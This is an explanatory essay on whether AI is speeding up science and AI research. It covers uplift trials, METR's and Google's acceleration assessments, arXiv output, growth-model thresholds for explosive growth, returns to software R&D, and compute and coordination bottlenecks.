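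The AI group did somewhat better on most tasks. For example, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group, although chance could explain the difference. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore can't rule out a large benefit. It also tested beginners with models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about what a professional biologist can do with late-2026 models.

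### AI research itself

Faster AI research could speed itself up most directly, because it improves the tools used to do it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in October, although machines had taken over some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above an earlier trend, and Google credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

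The two findings are compatible. If writing code takes 30 percent of the time in a project and becomes instantaneous, Amdahl's law implies that the whole project runs only about 1.4 times as fast. Researchers still have to choose experiments, wait for training runs and interpret the results.

The following month, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug successor systems, so even ordinary programming help would count. Google's methods may also have changed since the October report. But an interview is weaker evidence than a comparison of progress over time, because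 people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

In a 2025 experiment, METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the error in the programmers' estimates is still a reason to be cautious about people's impressions of how much AI speeds them up.

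METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached a very different conclusion from Google's. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

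AI's own contribution is even less certain than the total. If progress is 1.3 times as fast as before and AI caused just over half of the increase, AI has added about 15 percent to the old rate. If progress is three times as fast, the same share means AI has added about 100 percent. Outsiders can't narrow the range much, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

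Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The increase must also plausibly come from automation rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it.

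Anthropic's rate of progress doubled on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, but that result depends on how one measures capability. As with chess ratings, a constant gain in points can look linear or exponential depending on what the points represent. A doubled rate over one year could also be a single step up, like the jump in American productivity growth in 1995, or the start of a continuing acceleration. Still, the doubling is closer to what accelerating returns require than anything in the productivity statistics.

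Tests of what AI can do on its own give a mixed picture. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, because once a model passes nearly every task in a test, the test can't show how much better its successor is. A model that does well on tests still may not be able to replace a researcher. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch AI concluded that the models could not yet automate the organisation.

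### More papers from each scientist

AI makes papers easier to write, and scientists are posting many more of them. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before publication, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October, the site limited each person to two submissions a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, mentions a growing number of "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education.

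Use of AI for science has also grown quickly. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports that about 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, and that the number of such messages grew by nearly 50 percent in a year. Neither figure shows whether this use led to discoveries.

Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured how AI affected the output of individual scientists. They looked for signs of AI-written text in about two million preprints and compared authors who had started using AI with similar authors who had not. AI users then posted about a third more papers on arXiv, and over 50 percent more on sites for biology and the social sciences. The gains were largest for researchers who were probably not native speakers of English.

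Faster writing could explain much of this increase, even if discovery hasn't sped up. If writing takes a quarter of the time spent on a paper and becomes instantaneous, a scientist can produce a third more papers without doing experiments any faster. Writing probably takes a larger share of the time for people who struggle with English.

The same study suggests that AI has made good papers harder to recognise. Papers with more complex language were more likely to be published if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with it. Editors can no longer rely on polished prose as a rough sign of careful work.

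*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Qianyue Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, counting every kind of AI used in research, including older machine-learning methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, received nearly five times as many citations and became team leaders 1.4 years earlier. But AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5 percent narrower, and scientists who later built on it engaged with one another's work 22 percent less.

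The threefold difference in output probably exaggerates the effect of AI, since productive scientists with large budgets are more likely to adopt it. A plausible reason for the narrower range is that AI works best on questions with plenty of data, which draws researchers towards them. If this continues, AI could speed up established fields while fewer people open the new ones that long-run growth depends on. A difference of 5 percent is too small to show that this has happened.

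### Could AI slow science down?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* that AI may widen an existing gap between the number of papers and the amount of progress. They compare speeding up the production of papers to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

They attribute the bottleneck partly to scientists' limited attention. A scientist can read only so many papers, and when the number grows, readers concentrate on work that is already famous. Career incentives make this worse, since universities reward researchers for publishing often, which favours safe projects. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who studied 90 million papers and found that in larger fields, a larger share of citations goes to papers that are already well cited, leaving new ideas less chance to become established.

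Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to produce more errors. They found that mistakes in using machine learning had affected over 600 papers in 30 fields. They cite a review of more than 400 papers on diagnosing Covid-19 with AI, none of which had led to a clinically useful tool. Scientists who build on faulty papers waste time too.

Their last objection is that accurate predictions can keep people believing a bad theory. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth kept their forecasts accurate by adding more and more small circles, called epicycles, to the planets' paths. The better theory won because it was simpler, and training a model only to predict would not have steered it toward that theory.

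The evidence on attention is mixed. Hao and colleagues' results fit the warning, but Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI users cited a more varied set of works, including more books and more recent, less-cited papers. An AI system that can read everything may find a good but obscure paper that a person would miss. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that AI could help find errors and reproduce results, though they think journals and funders would have to encourage this.

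Prediction without understanding can also be useful. AlphaFold2 predicts protein structures without explaining how proteins fold, yet its users seem to have produced more experimental results. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AlphaFold does not score as disruptive on one index of scientific disruption, so at least some evidence that science is slowing may miss advances like it.

Mathematics in 2026 is the strongest counterexample to their argument, because AI solved old problems as well as adding papers. It is also the field where computers can best protect readers from errors. Their warning applies more strongly to medicine and the social sciences, where results are harder to check.

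Their argument also concerns progress per paper, researcher and dollar, and they acknowledge that the trend in total progress is less clear.

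## Whether automated research would compound

If AI speeds up research only once, growth settles at a new rate and stops accelerating. Automation could keep growth accelerating by restoring the old feedback loop between output and ideas. Until families began having fewer children, extra output fed more people, some of whom had new ideas. Today a company that doubles its income can't double the world's supply of good chemists, and a new chemist takes more than twenty years to raise and train.

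If software could do a chemist's work, a company could run twice as many copies by buying twice as many chips. Better software would let the same chips run more copies, and better hardware would let the same money buy more computing. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI can do expert-level AI research at today's running costs, one such company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

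Even that jump would happen only once. For research to compound, each gain has to bring another one at least as large.

### The condition for explosive growth

Davidson and colleagues extended their model of software and hardware to an economy in which AI does part of the work. Growth becomes explosive if:

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does: fY in producing goods and services, fS in software research, fH in hardware research and fA in research on all other technology. The βs measure diminishing returns in the three kinds of research, and α is the share of income that goes to capital.

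The sum is another version of *k*, the ratio of each gain to the one before. Suppose the supply of AI labour rises by 1 percent:

- Effort in software research rises by fS percent, because AI does only that share of the tasks. Software eventually improves by fS/βS percent.
- Hardware improves by fH/βH percent for the same reason.
- Output rises by fY percent, because AI also helps to produce goods.
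- Other technology improves by fA/βA percent. Output rises by more than that, since better technology makes it worthwhile to buy more machines, so the last term is also divided by 1 − α.

Better software and hardware directly increase AI labour, and higher output pays for more chips. Together, the four effects determine the percentage increase in AI labour in the next round.

If βS is 1, βH is 0.2, βA is about 3 and α is one third, full automation would make the four terms 1, 1, 5 and 0.5. The table shows how much automation would bring the sum to 1, first with these values and then with stronger diminishing returns in hardware.

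| Where AI does the tasks | Sum at full automation | Automation needed | Automation needed if βH were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.5 | 13 percent | 29 percent |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17 percent | 50 percent |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20 percent | 100 percent |
| Software research only | 1 | 100 percent | 100 percent |

These thresholds are low. Using a model fitted to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues simulated full automation of software research and automation of 5 percent of the tasks everywhere else. The sum is then about 1.3, and the model reached infinity within six years.

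### Why the thresholds are so low

Most of the sum comes from hardware. Its β of 0.2 matches the earlier estimate from transistor counts. That estimate is probably too low, because chip makers also benefited from better design software, materials and instruments.

A constant β also assumes that the next millionfold improvement will be proportionally no harder than the last. Transistors can't shrink below the size of atoms, so β must eventually rise unless engineers find a different way to build computers. The model has no such limit, which is why it can reach infinity.

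Fully automated software research already brings the sum to 1, so the simulated explosion doesn't depend on hardware alone. If βS were 1.2 instead of 1, the sum would still be about 1.16. If βS were 1.2 and βH were 1, the sum would fall to 0.96 and growth would fade.

The other important assumption is about how easily tasks can replace one another. The condition above assumes that a task keeps its weight however cheap it becomes. Suppose AI does 20 percent of hardware research and the supply of AI labour rises a thousandfold. Total research effort then rises about fourfold (1,000^0.2). If the least productive tasks held back the rest, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, effort could never rise by more than 25 percent, however much AI labour was added.

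The history of chip design suggests that the weak-link version is closer to the truth. For decades, software has done the circuit layout that once occupied many engineers. If those tasks had kept their original weight in chip research, computers might have passed the 20 percent threshold for hardware long ago. Yet chips kept improving at a steady rate while the number of researchers kept growing.

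Fast enough automation could still overcome such bottlenecks, so how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks matters more than a fixed threshold such as 13 percent.

Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. If that figure held for all software research, it would contribute 0.26 to the sum. Automating another 15 percent of hardware research would bring the sum to 1, assuming the small β and constant weights.

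### Returns to software research

Software research could compound on its own, without new chip factories, if its diminishing returns were weak enough. Researchers usually express the strength of these returns as *r*, which is λ/β in the growth equation. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, growth keeps accelerating if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below. Davidson and colleagues use a value of 1 for βS, which puts *r* exactly on the boundary when λ is 1.

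The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test every proposed change. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains how researchers converted each gain in Elo rating into the increase in computing that would have had the same effect. They measured effort by the number of tests. They estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.5 and 1.1.

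They also studied image recognition, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The middle estimates of *r* were all above 1, but the data for each field consisted of only one average rate of progress and a count of the people publishing papers. Epoch AI gives the chess result more weight. The same method gives an *r* of only about 0.25 for the American economy, so software is much closer to the threshold than technology as a whole.

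More recent estimates for AI are higher. According to Chan and colleagues, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months.

But while past researchers were improving software, the number of chips available for their experiments also grew. If faster hardware made better algorithms possible, researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would achieve less than these estimates imply. Epoch AI notes that software and hardware have improved at similar rates, as one would expect if each depended on the other. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

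### How close AI research is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate where AI research stands now, before full automation. They asked whether progress shows what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, one that would continue even if the number of human researchers and the computing power used for training stopped growing.

In their calculation, a new model scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and makes AI research 15 percent more productive. Because research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, they assume that 15 percent more effort eventually makes algorithms 15 percent more efficient. Judging from past models, this adds about one point to the index (0.15 × 6.5). The next gain is then as large as the first, so 15 percent per point is the threshold.

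The estimate of *k* comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the older model didn't clearly show that AI made programmers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which gives a *k* of about 0.56. With that value, the loop would eventually turn an improvement of 1 into a total of 2.3 and then stop.

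This is a rough calculation, and Cunningham and colleagues describe it that way. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gain in research productivity per point | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 9 percent | 15 percent |
| AI has doubled productivity, not quadrupled it | 4 percent | 15 percent |
| Staff make up only a third of research effort, and computing the rest | 3 percent | 15 percent |
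| The whole gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 19 percent | 15 percent |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 9 percent | 7 percent |

All of these alternatives are plausible. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They cite an earlier estimate that researchers' pay accounts for about a third of the cost of developing a model, and another estimate of tenfold yearly progress in algorithms. Based on the calculation, AI research was therefore more likely than not below the threshold in mid-2026, but it could have been above it.

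The gain per point is probably rising. Early language models were no use to researchers, so a better one added nothing, whereas recent models write most of the code. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which the company's AI made better research decisions than its human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That shows how much the company values AI's help, but it also means that research now uses far more input, and part of any speed-up will come from the extra spending.

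If the gain per point has risen since mid-2026, that would fit METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed by October. Google DeepMind, however, found no such acceleration in its own work.

### Whether AI capabilities have accelerated

If the loop were already strong, progress on general measures of AI should keep getting faster. It has sped up. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. Epoch AI's earlier analysis dated the speed-up to April 2024 and found that the rate rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year.

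Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity, to four measures of AI and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures (the ECI, an index of mathematical ability, and METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, a steeper one for reasoning models and a shallower one for the rest. Several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well, so the data don't show whether progress sped up once or is still accelerating.

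The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared. The three measures that did accelerate draw heavily on mathematics and programming, so progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

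Two straight lines suggest that a new method raised the pace once, but ordinary inputs can also explain the increase. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. That growth, together with algorithms that become three times as efficient each year, would add 16 to 18 points a year, a little more than Epoch AI observed. More than half of the gain would come from larger training runs, and that part would end if companies stopped enlarging them.

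The latest scores are above the trend line. The record in June 2026 was about 162.5, and at 14 points a year it would have reached 168 by early November. Epoch AI then reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. This could be the start of a steeper trend, but recent scores have a margin of error of around 3 points either way, and one or two strong releases can't show that the pace will keep rising.

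### Limits on adding researchers

Automated researchers would need computing power to run their experiments as well as to run themselves. Epoch AI estimates that about 90 percent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to work other than the final training of its products, most of it experiments. Extra researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting for results.

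The effect depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers makes software progress about 30 times as fast. That ceiling would rule out infinite growth but still allow a decade of progress in four months. The example corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.83, with thinking and experiments equally important at the start. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same researchers would only double the pace. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure the elasticity was inconclusive.

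Some algorithms also help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence by Hans Gundlach and others that past algorithmic progress was faster at large scale than at small scale. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once they needed more computing power than was available for training, and even a large number of AI researchers would have to wait for more chips.

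According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Further growth depends on factories, electricity and public consent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Research also differs from manufacturing in that a second team adds no knowledge if it writes the same paper as the first, whereas a second identical factory doubles the number of cars made. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the standard growth equation handles this badly. A λ below 1 allows for duplicated work, but the equation still implies that a large enough number of researchers could make any advance instantly. If λ is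 0.5, for example, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast.

Trammell gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times. A good simulator of the factory would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", and counts Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents as another example.

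These tools limit how many researchers can do useful work at the same time, so the outcome depends on how fast the tools improve. If they improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual condition for an explosion still holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation makes growth faster but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

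AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge as the others and can share their records instantly. But copies also have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Nobody has measured how quickly coordination tools improve. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to see when additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem shows that large groups can succeed, but without smaller groups for comparison, it's unclear how much the last few thousand agents added.

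### The shortest possible round

Each round of the loop takes time, even with unlimited chips and perfect coordination. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord, calls the length of a round the generation time. It matters more than the size of each gain, because growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the rounds keep getting shorter.

Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years, at which point speed becomes infinite.

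If no round can take less than three months, the first four doublings happen as before, within three years and nine months. After that, computer speed doubles every three months, which makes computers 16 times as fast each year. This growth is extremely rapid, but it is exponential because the doubling time is constant.

A minimum of months per round of improvement is realistic for some parts of AI research. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, although companies can also keep improving a finished model, and more efficient training would shorten the runs. Other rounds are much longer or shorter. Ord estimates that replacing today's most advanced method of printing chips would take decades, while an AI agent needs only seconds to rewrite the software that gives it tools and instructions. Such quick changes affect only a small part of what makes a system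 capable, so their gains probably run out soon.

Ord therefore expects an intelligence explosion, if one happens, to pass through several phases. Growth starts at the pace of human research and accelerates as machines take over and rounds get shorter. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth continues at a high but steady rate, then levels off as the technology approaches its limits. If an AI measure grew by 10, 20 and then 30 percent in successive months, it would be in the accelerating phase, but this wouldn't show that it was heading for infinity.

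This picture weakens the case for a mathematical singularity much more than the case for rapid change. If AI progress became ten times as fast and then held steady, each year would still bring advances that now take a decade.

### From AI to other fields

An AI system could become very good at improving AI without becoming equally good at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in the wider economy. In their simplest model, AI research improves both kinds of capability, but only the narrow ones feed back into that research.

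The two kinds of capability can therefore grow at different rates. Suppose the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and four times in the third. Suppose also that each doubling adds 4 points to some measure of broad ability in the first year, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. Broad ability then rises by 4 points every year. AI research would accelerate rapidly while medicine and engineering progressed at a steady rate.

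Such a split is plausible because AI can quickly check its own work in AI research, as it can in mathematics. Chan and colleagues point out that biology may have to rely on slower, noisier and more expensive real-world feedback. They also warn that even AI that surpasses people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

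A lack of broad progress could also slow the narrow loop, because AI companies need money for chips. Leading AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but investors fund most of what these companies spend. If AI kept getting better at AI research without becoming much more useful to customers, investors might eventually stop paying for larger training runs.

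Progress could also spread in the other direction. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to raise test scores might discover how to learn new skills from only a few examples, or how to keep learning while in use. Such a system would need much less data to master a new field.
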